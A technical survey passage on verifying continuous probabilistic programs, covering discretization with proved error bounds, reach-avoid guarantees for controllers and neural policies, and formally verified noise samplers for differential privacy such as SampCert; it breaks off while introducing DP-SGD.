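### What each adequacy theorem leaves out

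The adequacy theorem of Eris bounds the probability of a wrong answer, but a program that never terminates satisfies every specification without any error credits. The bounds proved for the samplers in Continuous-Eris have the same limitation. They become exact statements about the distribution only if one accepts Karney's paper proof of termination or proves termination in another logic. This gap is harmless if a bad output is the only risk, but it matters when something needs an answer to proceed, such as a controller waiting for its next command.

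Total Eris and Continuous Total Eris can prove that a program terminates with probability 1, but they don't bound its running time. Such a program can still take infinitely many steps on average. One example is a program that moves a counter up or down by 1 with equal probability and stops when the counter first returns to zero. Bounding the expected number of steps requires a different logic, such as Tachis, which covers the same language as Eris.

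The theorem about the normal sampler in Continuous Total Eris also assumes a command, `urand`, that no computer can execute because it returns infinitely many digits at once. A runnable version has to generate digits on demand, as in Continuous-Eris, or use floating-point numbers, and the theorem covers neither. Continuous-Eris avoids this assumption, but its results apply to only one way of generating uniform real numbers.

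Sato and colleagues prove that every statement derivable in PPV is true in their quasi-Borel model, assuming that every program terminates and none conditions on an event of probability zero. With reparameterization, the user proves a theorem about the translated Lean function, so a mistake in the translator could make the theorem false for the original Python program.

All of these methods also leave a gap between the proof and the running program. They assume the basic random draws are uniform and independent, and Eris and its extensions cover only programs in a small model language with unbounded integers.

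## Replacing a continuous model by a discrete one with a proved error

With the program logics described so far, a person works out the proof and a proof assistant checks it. Automated tools can take over much of this work, but most of them need finite sums or finite tables instead of integrals. To use them on a continuous model, one has to discretize the model and prove a bound on how far the discrete answer can be from the true one.

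### Estimates and bounds

Suppose a program draws *x* and *y* uniformly from [0,1] and succeeds if *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1. The successful pairs fill a quarter of a circle of radius 1, so the probability of success is π/4, or about 0.785. A simple discretization divides the square into equal cells and moves all of each cell's probability to its midpoint. On a 2-by-2 grid, three of the four midpoints lie in the quarter circle, so the estimate is 0.75. On a 4-by-4 grid, 13 of the 16 do, so the estimate is 0.8125. The first estimate is too low and the second is too high, but someone who didn't know the true value couldn't tell that from the estimates, so neither proves an upper or a lower bound.

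Counting cells instead of midpoints does give bounds. The *lower sum* includes only the cells that lie entirely inside the quarter circle, and the *upper sum* includes every cell that contains any point of it. On the 4-by-4 grid, the lower sum includes 8 of the 16 cells and the upper sum includes 15, so the true probability must lie between 0.5 and 0.9375, which is a wide range.

The range narrows slowly as the grid gets finer. On an *n*-by-*n* grid, 2*n* − 1 cells are only partly inside, so the two sums differ by (2*n* − 1)/*n*². To get the difference below 0.001, we need about 2,000 subdivisions on each side, or four million cells.

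### Upper sums in an automated verifier

Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, use these sums to verify programs with loops. Their method calculates weakest pre-expectations (expected final values as a function of the starting state), but replaces the integral for each uniform draw with a sum. For an upper bound on the expectation of *f*(*x*), it cuts [0,1] into *n* equal intervals and averages the suprema of *f* over them:

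(1/*n*) Σ sup { *f*(*x*) : *i*/*n* ≤ *x* ≤ (*i* + 1)/*n* }, for *i* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1.

Using the infimum (the greatest lower bound) in each interval gives a lower bound instead. The bounds are correct for every *n*, even if *f* has no Riemann integral.

Calculating a supremum can be a hard optimization problem, so the verifier checks a "for all" condition instead. The supremum of a set is at most *b* exactly when every member of the set is at most *b*. In the quarter-circle example with 16 subdivisions, the condition is that however we pick one point from each of the 256 cells, at most 85% of the chosen points lie in the quarter circle. The verifier passes such conditions to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas combining logic and arithmetic are true.

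Batz and colleagues use Caesar, an existing verifier for discrete probabilistic programs, so they did not have to write a new one. A Caesar program can pick an arbitrary value from an interval, and Caesar can verify the program assuming the worst choice. They translate a uniform draw into a random choice among *n* intervals, followed by an arbitrary choice within the selected one.

Now suppose the program repeats the experiment *M* times and counts the successes. To bound the expected count for every *M* at once, the user has to supply a *loop invariant*, an expression whose expected value never increases from one round to the next. Here it is

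count + 0.85 × (rounds left).

In each round the second term falls by 0.85, and the count rises on average by at most the upper sum, which is 214/256 (about 0.836) for 16 subdivisions. The whole expression therefore never increases on average. It starts at 0.85*M* and ends equal to the final count, so the expected final count is at most 0.85*M*.

Batz and colleagues also looked for the smallest bounds they could verify within 180 seconds. The table gives the results for this program and for one that adds up *M* uniform draws.

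| Subdivisions | Successes in *M* rounds | Time (s) | Sum of *M* draws | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000*M* | 0.03 | 0.750*M* | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.938*M* | 0.05 | 0.625*M* | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.875*M* | 0.38 | 0.565*M* | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.837*M* | 10.05 | 0.532*M* | 2.15 |
| 32 | none | timeout | none | timeout |
| True value | 0.785*M* | | 0.5*M* | |

Going from 8 to 16 subdivisions removed about 40% of the error in the first program's bound but took 26 times as long. The formula's size grows roughly as *nᵏ* for a program with *k* draws in its text, so the method can't handle programs with many different draws.

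A grid that is too coarse may give no bound. In another of their examples, a tortoise moves one step per round, and a hare flips a coin to decide whether to jump a random distance between 0 and 10. The invariant bounds the expected number of rounds until the hare is ahead by a constant times the tortoise's lead plus 2. With two subdivisions, no constant works, because the upper sum counts every jump shorter than 5 as zero. The constant is 8 with four subdivisions and 3.012 with sixteen.

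A poor invariant can add far more error than a coarse grid. For programs that discard some runs, the method divides an upper bound on the expectation by a lower bound on the probability that a run survives. One example adds up *M* uniform draws and keeps only runs in which every draw is at most 1/2, so the true average is *M*/4. The verified bound is 1.5*M*/(8 × 0.5ᴹ). For *M* = 1 this is 0.375 instead of 0.25, but for *M* = 10 it is 1,920 instead of 2.5. Most of the error comes from the invariant for the numerator, which does not account for how rarely a run survives ten draws.

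For programs without loops whose calculations and tests use only polynomials, Batz and colleagues prove that both the lower and upper sums converge to the true expectation as the grid gets finer. For programs with loops, the lower sums still converge if the loops are also followed for more and more rounds, so a long enough search will refute any false upper bound. The upper sums may not converge to the true expectation. Their counterexample is a program that draws *z* uniformly from [0,1] and then searches for two whole numbers with ratio *z*. It stops only if *z* is rational, which has probability 0, but every interval contains a rational number, so the upper sum is 1 on every grid. The function being summed, which is 1 if *z* is rational and 0 otherwise, is the same one that Continuous-Eris could not integrate.

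The method has other restrictions. Users have to find the invariants themselves, and for a loop, these can prove only upper bounds on expected values. Variables must be non-negative, and programs can't use data structures. The only built-in continuous distribution is the uniform one. Programs can generate some others from it, but normal and Laplace draws require functions that polynomials can't express exactly.

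### Exact discretization

Some continuous programs need no approximation. Wu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)*, describe SLICE, a tool for programs that use continuous values only in comparisons with constants. SLICE collects all the constants that a value could be compared with and cuts the number line at each one. Two numbers between the same pair of cuts give the same result in every comparison, so it is enough to know which interval the value is in.

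For example, suppose a program draws *x* from the standard normal distribution. If *x* is below 0.8, the program returns whether *x* is below 0.1. Otherwise, it returns whether *x* is below 2. The cuts are at 0.1, 0.8 and 2.

| Interval | Number | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 0.5398 | true |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.2483 | false |
| 0.8 to 2 | 2 | 0.1891 | true |
| 2 and above | 3 | 0.0228 | false |

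SLICE replaces the normal draw with a random choice among the numbers 0 to 3 and translates the comparisons, so that "*x* < 0.8" becomes "number < 2". The new program returns "true" with probability 0.5398 + 0.1891 = 0.7289, the same as the original. The table rounds the interval probabilities, but dividing the distribution into intervals adds no error.

The constants can be hard to find because they may come from distant parts of a program. Suppose the program sets *y* to 1.8 if *x* is below 1.5 and to 0.3 otherwise, and later tests whether *x* ≤ *y*. The code compares *x* directly only with 1.5, but *x* also needs cuts at 0.3 and 1.8 because *y* can take those values in the later test. SLICE tracks the cuts with a type system, a set of rules that attaches information to every expression. The type of a number records the cuts it needs and also lists its possible values if there are finitely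 many. Wu and colleagues prove that the transformation preserves the probability of each answer to a yes-or-no question.

The method fails when a program compares two random real numbers. Let *x* and *y* be independent uniform draws from [0,1], and suppose the program tests whether *x* < *y*. Given *x*, the test succeeds with probability 1 − *x*. This probability is different for every *x*, so no two values of *x* are interchangeable, and no finite set of intervals can preserve all the information that matters. With *n* equal intervals, both draws land in the same one with probability 1/*n*, and the interval numbers then don't determine which draw is larger.

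Flipping a coin in those cases would give the right probability for a single comparison but not for several. If three draws *x*, *y* and *z* share an interval, three separate coin flips have a 1/4 probability of giving either *x* < *y*, *y* < *z* and *z* < *x*, or the reverse of all three, and both results are impossible for real numbers.

SLICE also excludes arithmetic on continuous values, so it can't handle the quarter-circle program. Conditioning on an event of probability zero, such as a normal draw being exactly 0.5, returns no distribution. Wu and colleagues advise users to condition on a narrow interval instead, but users must then judge whether the interval is narrow enough.

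Within these limits, SLICE handles some complicated programs. One example sets up four intervals with partly random endpoints, then draws normally distributed points, with a 10% chance of stopping before each one. A run can draw any number of points, but the discretized program has only finitely many possible states. Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in finite models, puts the probability that every interval contains at least one point at about 0.0345.

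### Controllers on a grid

A controller chooses actions for a system, such as a vehicle, whose next state depends on its current state, the action and random noise. A typical guarantee, called a *reach-avoid* specification, is that with at least a given probability, the vehicle reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe area. Positions, speeds and headings are continuous, and the vehicle may need hundreds of steps, so calculating the probability directly would mean evaluating hundreds of nested integrals.

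The usual approach divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. This is a finite model that lists the probability of each next state for every state and action. A solver can then find a controller and its probability of success. However, the model treats all points in a cell alike, even though a vehicle at one edge may have a different probability of success from a vehicle at the other.

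One remedy is to bound the difference separately. *FAUST²* (2014), which presents an early tool for this, gives the error for a single step as *h* × δ × *v*. In this formula, δ is the largest diameter of a cell, *v* is the volume of the state space, and *h* is a *Lipschitz constant*, here a limit on how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. Over *N* steps the errors add up to at most *N* × *h* × δ × *v*, as in the earlier rule for repeated draws.

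Suppose *h* = 10 and *v* = 1, and we want an error of at most 0.1 over 10 steps. The cells must then have a diameter of 0.001. Covering a square takes 2 million square cells of this diameter, and covering a cube takes about 5.2 billion cubic ones. For 100 steps, the diameter must be ten times smaller, which multiplies the number of cells by 100 in the square and by 1,000 in the cube.

An *interval MDP* includes the error in the model. For each next cell, it has a lower and an upper bound on the probability, instead of a single value, and these bounds hold for every starting point in the current cell. The solver looks for the controller with the best guaranteed result, assuming the worst probabilities within the bounds at every step. In a case study in *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019), this approach had about a tenth of the error of the older FAUST² tool on the same grid, and only FAUST²'s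 error kept growing with the number of steps.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, calculate the bounds by also dividing the noise into cells. For each noise cell, they find everywhere the system could end up from anywhere in its current cell. The lower bound for a region is again a lower sum, which adds up the probabilities of the noise cells that always lead into the region, and the upper bound is an upper sum, which adds up the probabilities of those that can.

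Bounding each region's probability separately loses information, as one of their examples shows. The noise has five equally likely cells, and the next state lies in one of six regions in a row. The first noise cell leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6. No noise cell always leads to the same region, so the lower bound on each region's probability is 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for regions 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others. The interval MDP therefore allows probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for the first three regions and 0 for the rest. That can't happen, because the fifth noise cell always leads to region 5 or 6. If those two regions are the goal, the interval MDP gives a lower bound of 0 on the probability of success, but the true probability is at least 1/5.

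Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative, a *set-valued MDP*, keeps the missing information by recording that with probability 1/5 the next region is 5 or 6, without specifying which. To find the guaranteed result of an action, the solver takes the worst region for each noise cell and averages over the noise cells. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that for the same cells the resulting bounds are never worse than those of an interval MDP.

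One test case is a simulated vehicle with three state variables. It is subject to friction and random disturbances to its steering, and its discrete model has 27,001 cells. For 100 randomly chosen starting cells, the table compares the average proved lower bound on the probability of success with the success rate in simulations from those cells.

| Noise cells | Interval MDP: proved | Simulated | Minutes | Set-valued MDP: proved | Simulated | Minutes |
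|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.048 | 0.866 | 7 | 0.411 | 0.913 | 12 |
| 65 | 0.243 | 0.874 | 9 | 0.605 | 0.910 | 17 |
| 101 | 0.479 | 0.880 | 13 | 0.707 | 0.909 | 28 |

A good controller can have a low proved bound. With 37 noise cells, the interval MDP guarantees only about 5% success for a controller that succeeds 87% of the time. Even the best result guarantees 71% for a controller that succeeds 91% of the time. The controllers perform about equally well throughout the table, so the guarantees improve from row to row mainly because the proof gets tighter.

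Another of their test cases, a heating system, shows how the grid grows with the number of state variables. With 12 temperature ranges per room and one cell for everything outside the safe range, two rooms need 145 cells, three need 1,729 and four need 20,737. The guarantee from the interval MDP falls from 0.974 to 0.857, while the guarantee from the set-valued MDP falls only from 0.989 to 0.975. Ten rooms at the same resolution would need about 62 billion cells with either method.

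All these calculations assume that the system's equations and the noise distribution are known. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) instead learns an interval MDP from noisy observations. The guarantee then holds only with high confidence, because the observations might be unrepresentative. The user also still has to supply a Lipschitz constant for the unknown system. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar procedure and notes that the allowance for unobserved behaviour can enlarge the sets of reachable states so much that the model includes transitions that never occur in the data.

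### Certificates for neural policies

Reinforcement learning often produces a controller in the form of a neural network, called a *policy*, that calculates an action from the current state. Instead of building a finite model of the whole system, one can prove a guarantee for a policy by finding a *certificate*. This is a function *V* that assigns a positive number to every state, roughly a measure of danger. To prove that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least ρ, *V* has to meet three conditions:

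- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
- *V* is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, whenever *V* is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount.

For ρ = 0.99, *V* starts at 1 or less and has to reach 100 before the system can enter an unsafe state. If more than 1% of runs reached 100, those runs alone would raise the average of *V* above 1, but the average can only fall. The other runs can't stay outside the goal forever, because *V* would keep falling on average and can't become negative. At least 99% of runs therefore reach the goal safely.

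Researchers usually train a second neural network to serve as *V*, then must prove that it meets the conditions at infinitely many states. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) did this for a related stability guarantee by checking the points of a grid and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) extended the method to reach-avoid specifications.

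Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give an improved version. At each grid point, the expected value of *V* after one step must be less than

(a lower bound on *V* in the surrounding cell) − τ*K*,

where τ is the size of the cell and *K* limits how fast the value of *V* after one step can change with the current state. Moving from the grid point to another state in the cell changes the expected value by at most τ*K*, so the condition at the grid point implies the condition for the whole cell. *K* is *L_V* × *L_f* × (*L*_π + 1), where the three factors contain the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the policy. The expected value is itself an integral over the noise, so the program replaces it with an upper sum over noise cells.

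This check takes more computation when the guarantee is stronger. For ρ = 0.999999, *V* has to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe states. If the two sets of states are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant of *V* is at least 999,999, and the cells have to be tiny to keep τ*K* small. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of *V* instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They adapt the third condition to logarithms and prove that the original guarantee still follows. In an example with ρ = 0.9999, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in every dimension. They also calculate smaller Lipschitz constants for the networks than earlier methods did.

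Their program alternates between training and checking. If the check fails at a grid point, the program either divides the surrounding cell further or returns the point as a counterexample for more training. Training changes both the policy and the certificate, so the final guarantee applies to the adjusted policy, not the one the user supplied.

They tested the method on small networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On all four benchmarks with two state variables, it proved a success probability of 99.9999% in less than three minutes on average. Their own implementation of the earlier method reached 99.9% on one of these benchmarks and 80% on two, and failed on the fourth. With three state variables, the new method proved 99.9999% on one benchmark in about eight minutes, but only 99.99% on the other. With four state variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in five of ten attempts.

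These probabilities are much higher than those Gracia and Lahijanian prove, but the systems and specifications differ, so the comparison doesn't show that certificates are the better method. Both approaches depend on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Guarantees this strong also depend heavily on the noise model. Badings and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded, which excludes an untruncated normal distribution. If the real noise exceeds the assumed limit with probability 10⁻⁸ per step, it does so at least once in 100 steps with probability up to 10⁻⁶. The bound on the failure probability then rises from one in a million to two in a million. Gracia and Lahijanian allow unbounded noise by assigning everything outside a large box to one extra noise cell, so the calculation includes the probability of extreme noise.

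## Verified noise for differential privacy

In differential privacy, the designer chooses the noise, whereas noise in control problems comes from the outside world and has to be modeled. The difficulty is writing a program that produces the chosen noise. Early implementations sampled continuous noise in floating-point arithmetic, and rounding broke the privacy guarantee. Switching to a discrete distribution that a program can sample exactly restored the guarantee.

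### Why ideal noise is private

Under pure differential privacy, switching to a neighbouring dataset changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε. Approximate differential privacy allows an extra δ.

The standard way to get pure privacy is the *Laplace mechanism*. Suppose that the true answer to a query changes by at most Δ, its *sensitivity*, between neighbouring datasets. The mechanism adds a random number with density e^(−|*x*|/*b*)/(2*b*), where *b* = Δ/ε. If the true answers for two neighbours are *z* and *z*′, the ratio of their densities at a result *x* is

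e^((|*x* − *z*′| − |*x* − *z*|)/*b*) ≤ e^(|*z* − *z*′|/*b*) ≤ e^(Δ/*b*) = e^ε.

The first step uses the triangle inequality. Since the bound holds at every point, integrating it over any set of results gives the definition of differential privacy. For a count of people, Δ is 1, so noise with *b* = 1 gives ε = 1.

Gaussian (normal) noise can't give pure privacy, because the ratio of two shifted normal densities grows without limit in the tails. *Zero-concentrated* differential privacy suits it better. It uses the Rényi divergence, which for a number α > 1 is

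D_α(*P*, *Q*) = ln(Σ *P*(*x*)^α *Q*(*x*)^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

with an integral over densities in the continuous case. A mechanism is ρ-zero-concentrated private if D_α is at most αρ for every α > 1 and every pair of neighbours. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ achieves ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

The values of ρ add up over repeated releases. A ρ-private mechanism also has approximate privacy with ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1 and σ = 10, one release has ρ = 0.005, and ε is 0.53 at δ = 0.000001. After 100 releases, ρ is 0.5 and ε is 5.8 at the same δ. Adding up the 100 separate approximate privacy guarantees would give ε = 53 and δ = 0.0001.

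### The floating-point attack

A textbook program for Laplace noise draws a uniform number *u*, calculates −*b* ln *u*, gives it a random sign and adds the result to the true answer. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012), Ilya Mironov showed that in floating-point arithmetic this program can output only some of the representable numbers, and that the set of possible outputs depends on the true answer. All four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available had this vulnerability.

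Decimal arithmetic with two significant digits shows the effect. Let *b* = 1 and let *u* be one of 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0, with equal probability. The logarithms then round to ten possible sizes of noise, from 0 to 2.3. Adding them to a true count of 0 or 1, and rounding again, gives these results:

| True count | Possible results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, ±0.11, ±0.22, ±0.36, ±0.51, ±0.69, ±0.92, ±1.2, ±1.6, ±2.3 |
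| 1 | −1.3, −0.6, −0.2, 0.08, 0.31, 0.49, 0.64, 0.78, 0.89, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.3 |

The lists share only 1.2, which has probability 1/20 under either count. The other 19 times out of 20, anyone who knows that the count is 0 or 1 can tell which it is from the result, although ideal noise would give ε = 1. Real machine numbers are much denser and the lists overlap more, but an attacker can still test whether a particular answer could have produced a particular published number.

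Mironov's fix rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid and forces it into a fixed range. In the toy example, we can round to the nearest whole number and replace anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 2 with 2.

| True count | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

No ratio exceeds 3, so the repaired program has pure privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Rounding alone would not be enough, because only a count of 1 could produce the result 3. Mironov proved that the real version also increases ε slightly, given some assumptions about the machine's arithmetic. According to de Medeiros and colleagues, nobody has worked out the exact distribution of the fix's output.

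In 2022, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues reported in *Are We There Yet?* that a similar attack works on Gaussian noise, including the noise in privately trained neural networks, with success rates of up to 92.6%. In the same year, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues showed in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that when a query adds up many floating-point numbers, one person's record can change the rounded total by more than it changes the true total. The program then adds too little noise, however good its sampler is.

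### SampCert's interface for privacy

SampCert, a Lean library by de Medeiros and colleagues, uses no floating-point numbers. It adds integer noise to queries that return integers, and its samplers calculate with whole numbers and fractions. Its more than 12,000 lines of proof cover both the privacy theory and the samplers.

Since there are several definitions of privacy, the library begins with an abstract one that has a single parameter γ. To use a particular definition, someone has to prove a short list of facts about it:

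- A mechanism that satisfies the definition for γ also satisfies it for any larger value.
- Running two mechanisms one after the other adds their parameters, even if the second depends on the first one's result.
- Processing a result without looking at the data again costs nothing.
- A mechanism that ignores the data has γ = 0.
- Some value of γ is strong enough to imply approximate privacy with any desired ε and any δ above 0.

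De Medeiros and colleagues proved these facts for pure and for zero-concentrated privacy, so a proof that uses only the interface holds for both. Their example is a histogram, which sorts people into *n* bins and publishes a noisy count for each. If every count has parameter γ/*n*, the whole histogram has parameter γ. The full proof takes fewer than 50 lines.

That histogram is noisier than necessary, because adding or removing one person changes only one bin. An optional rule for mechanisms that use separate parts of the data lets each bin use the full γ. The rule has been proved for pure privacy. For 20 bins and ε = 1, it reduces the scale of the Laplace noise in each bin from 20 to 1.

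Some mechanisms need a proof for one specific definition of privacy. The *sparse vector technique* goes through a stream of queries and reports the first whose noisy answer exceeds a noisy threshold, and its privacy loss doesn't depend on how many queries it tries. De Medeiros and colleagues rewrote this program through seven intermediate versions until it matched the random variables in the textbook proof. They also had to add a condition on the queries, which holds, for example, if all answers are above some minimum. Without such a condition the program might search forever, a possibility the textbook does not discuss, and SampCert defines privacy only for programs that stop with probability 1.

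### Loops without normalization

The samplers are written in a small language called SLANG. A SLANG program denotes a *mass function*, the kind of table mentioned earlier whose entries need not add up to 1. A user who proves that the entries do add up to 1 can convert the program to Mathlib's `PMF` type.

Allowing the entries to total less than 1 makes loops easier to handle. Take a program that flips a fair coin until the first tail and returns the number of flips. If we cut it off after three flips, the results 1, 2 and 3 have mass 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the missing 1/8 belongs to runs that have not finished. A fourth flip adds 1/16 for the result 4 and leaves the earlier entries unchanged. If the entries had to total 1 at every stage, they would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after three flips, and all of them would change after the fourth.

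The proof for this loop therefore shows that each result reaches its intended mass after some number of rounds, and that further rounds don't change that mass. It doesn't require a formula for the probability distribution partway through the loop. Because the method treats outcomes one at a time, de Medeiros and colleagues expect that it would be hard to extend to continuous distributions.

### Sampling the discrete Laplace distribution

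The discrete Laplace distribution with scale *t* gives each integer *k* a probability proportional to e^(−|*k*|/*t*). The noise in the earlier hospital example follows this distribution with *t* = 1.

The simpler of SampCert's two samplers repeats a trial that succeeds with probability e^(−1/*t*) and counts the successes before the first failure. It then flips a coin to choose the sign. A separate verified routine runs the trials using integer arithmetic, without calculating an exponential.

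Because +0 and −0 are the same number, the sampler discards one of the two whenever it comes up and starts again. Omitting this step would make zero 2*e* times as likely as one when *t* = 1, instead of *e* times. The program's true ε would then be 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, and a few test runs might not reveal the mistake.

The second sampler comes from an algorithm by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke that the US Census Bureau uses. The sampler generates large noise values in two parts, which is much faster when the scale is large. De Medeiros and colleagues proved that both samplers have the same distribution, so the program can pick the faster one for a given scale and the privacy proofs still apply.

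### Sampling the discrete Gaussian distribution

The discrete Gaussian distribution gives each integer *k* a probability proportional to e^(−*k*²/(2σ²)). Its sampler draws *k* from the discrete Laplace distribution with a whole-number scale *t* just above σ, then keeps it with probability

e^(−(|*k*| − σ²/*t*)²/(2σ²))

and otherwise starts again. When we multiply this by the Laplace weight e^(−|*k*|/*t*), the terms in |*k*| cancel, leaving e^(−*k*²/(2σ²)) times a constant. The values it keeps therefore have the right distribution.

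Proving that this noise is private takes more work than in the continuous case. Suppose that two neighbouring datasets have true answers 0 and *m*. Completing the square in the formula for the Rényi divergence gives

D_α = α*m*²/(2σ²) + ln(*S*(α*m*)/*S*(0)) / (α − 1), where *S*(*a*) = Σ e^(−(*k* − *a*)²/(2σ²)) over all integers *k*.

The first term is the value for continuous noise. The second term would be zero if *S* were an integral, because shifting the curve by *a* would not change the area. But *S* is a sum over the integers, so it changes when *a* isn't a whole number. For σ = 0.5, *S*(0) is about 1.271 and *S*(0.5) is about 1.235. The discrete noise is at least as private as the continuous noise if *S* is never larger than *S*(0).

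The Poisson summation formula, a result from Fourier analysis, rewrites *S* as a sum of waves:

*S*(*a*) = σ√(2π) · Σ e^(−2π²σ²*j*²) cos(2π*ja*), over all integers *j*.

Every coefficient is positive and no cosine exceeds 1. All the cosines equal 1 at *a* = 0, so *S* is largest there. De Medeiros and colleagues knew of no simple proof that avoids this step, and Mathlib already contained the formula. Users of CertiPriv, an older Rocq development, had to prove a similar bound themselves, and it included no finished example.

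### From the proof to Amazon's servers

Lean can't run a mass function because a machine can't store Mathlib's real numbers. SampCert offers two ways to get a program that runs. In the first, Lean's own compiler translates the samplers, and five short C++ functions supply the operations it can't translate: returning a value, running two steps in sequence, drawing a random byte, looping, and starting the program. In the second, a translator written in Lean converts the samplers into Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Dafny's compiler converts them into Python. Amazon Web Services uses the second route for its differential privacy service.

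The *trusted base* is everything that must be right but that the proof does not check. For the samplers it contains:

- Lean's kernel, the axioms, and the definitions that the theorems use;
- on the first route, Lean's compiler, the C++ compiler and the 57 lines of C++;
- on the second route, the translator to Dafny, Dafny's compiler and Python;
- the operating system and the hardware, including the assumption that the random bytes are uniform and independent.

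The 57 lines still contain a gap, because the published C++ function reads a byte from the operating system and returns it without checking that the read succeeded. The proof's assumption about random bytes therefore has to hold even when a read fails. De Medeiros and colleagues statistically tested samples from both routes against the intended distributions, which could expose a gross translation error but not a rare one.

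Amazon runs only the samplers. The verified histogram and the other queries are also executable, but would have been harder to connect to Amazon's highly optimized database. Unverified code therefore calculates the true answer, determines its sensitivity and chooses the scale of the noise. If that code underestimates the sensitivity, even a correct sampler will add too little noise for the intended ε.

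Exactness did not make the samplers slow. For Gaussian noise, the Python version is more than twice as fast as Canonne and colleagues' own implementation over the tested range, and its running time stays roughly constant as the standard deviation grows. IBM's diffprivlib is faster for small standard deviations, but its running time grows in proportion to the standard deviation, and it calculates some parameters in floating point.

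The proofs do not cover timing, because the privacy definition covers only what an observer can learn from the published number. The simple Laplace sampler performs one more trial for each unit of noise, so anyone who can time it can estimate the size of the noise. Adding that size to the published result or subtracting it gives two candidates for the true answer. Jin and colleagues used this kind of attack on sums protected by discrete Laplace noise and succeeded in up to 99.65% of cases. De Medeiros and colleagues leave a proof that rules out timing leaks to future work.

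### Continuous noise in Isabelle

*Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato and Minamide, 2024) formalizes the Laplace mechanism with ideal real-valued noise. Its definition of privacy uses general measures and allows any choice of which datasets count as neighbours. Because Isabelle's discrete distributions are also measures, the general theorems apply to them too.

Unlike SampCert, the library allows queries that return real numbers, such as averages, and noise that has a density. It also includes *group privacy*, which means that if a mechanism has pure privacy with parameter ε, datasets that differ in *k* records satisfy the same inequality with *k*ε in place of ε. SampCert represents a database as a plain list and, according to de Medeiros and colleagues, can't express some properties of this kind.

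The main example, *report noisy max*, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each of *m* counts and publishes only which one came out largest. This is ε-differentially private, though treating it as *m* separate releases gives a guarantee of only *m*ε. The proof fixes the noise on every count except the *i*-th, so count *i* is reported if its own noise exceeds some threshold. Adding one person raises each count by 0 or 1, which moves the threshold by at most 1 in either direction, and moving it by 1 changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. For 100 counts and ε = 0.1, this proof gives a guarantee of 0.1 instead of 10.

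Sato and Minamide proved that the ideal mechanism is private, not that any running program is. The four systems that Mironov attacked were meant to implement this mechanism, and the theorem would have held even as he attacked them. Sato and Minamide mention floating-point mechanisms and executable code as possible extensions. Their continuous theorem is still useful for such work, because Mironov's proof for the repaired program compares that program with the ideal mechanism.

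Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, added continuous Gaussian noise and a theorem about when discretizing is safe. If a mechanism sorts its possible results into finitely many cells and publishes only the cell containing the result, the Rényi divergence between the outputs for two datasets can't increase, and with suitable cells it comes arbitrarily close to the divergence before sorting. The proof of the underlying approximation takes about 3,300 lines. Sato needed this approximation to reduce the continuous case to finite tables and so prove that privacy parameters are additive.

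Rounding a noisy answer to a fixed grid therefore preserves the privacy guarantee. The guarantee failed in the toy attack because the program rounded the noise before adding the true count, so each count had its own grid.

### Exact real noise

A program can also sample continuous noise without rounding it, by generating its digits on demand. Liu and colleagues verified a Laplace sampler of this kind in Continuous-Eris, the logic for exact samplers described earlier. A private mechanism could add this partially generated noise to the true answer, generate digits until the nearest grid point is clear, and publish that point. By Sato's theorem, the result would be as private as the ideal Laplace mechanism.

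This approach doesn't require choosing a discrete noise distribution or bounding a rounding error. Liu and colleagues proved that their Laplace sampler satisfies an accuracy bound from the privacy literature, which limits how often the noise is large, but they did not prove that a mechanism using the sampler is private. The program's running time could also leak information, because the number of digits it has to generate depends on the result.

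SampCert is more practical for counts and other integers because its privacy theorem already applies to its sampler. Digits on demand would be more natural for averages or measurements, because SampCert users must first convert the query to whole numbers of some small unit and bound its sensitivity in that unit.

### How records join a batch

Exact noise does not help if the privacy calculation describes a different algorithm from the one being run, as has happened in model training. *Differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD) trains a model in many small steps. In each step, the program selects a batch of records. For each record, it calculates a *gradient*, which indicates how to change the model to fit that record better. It then shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the model.

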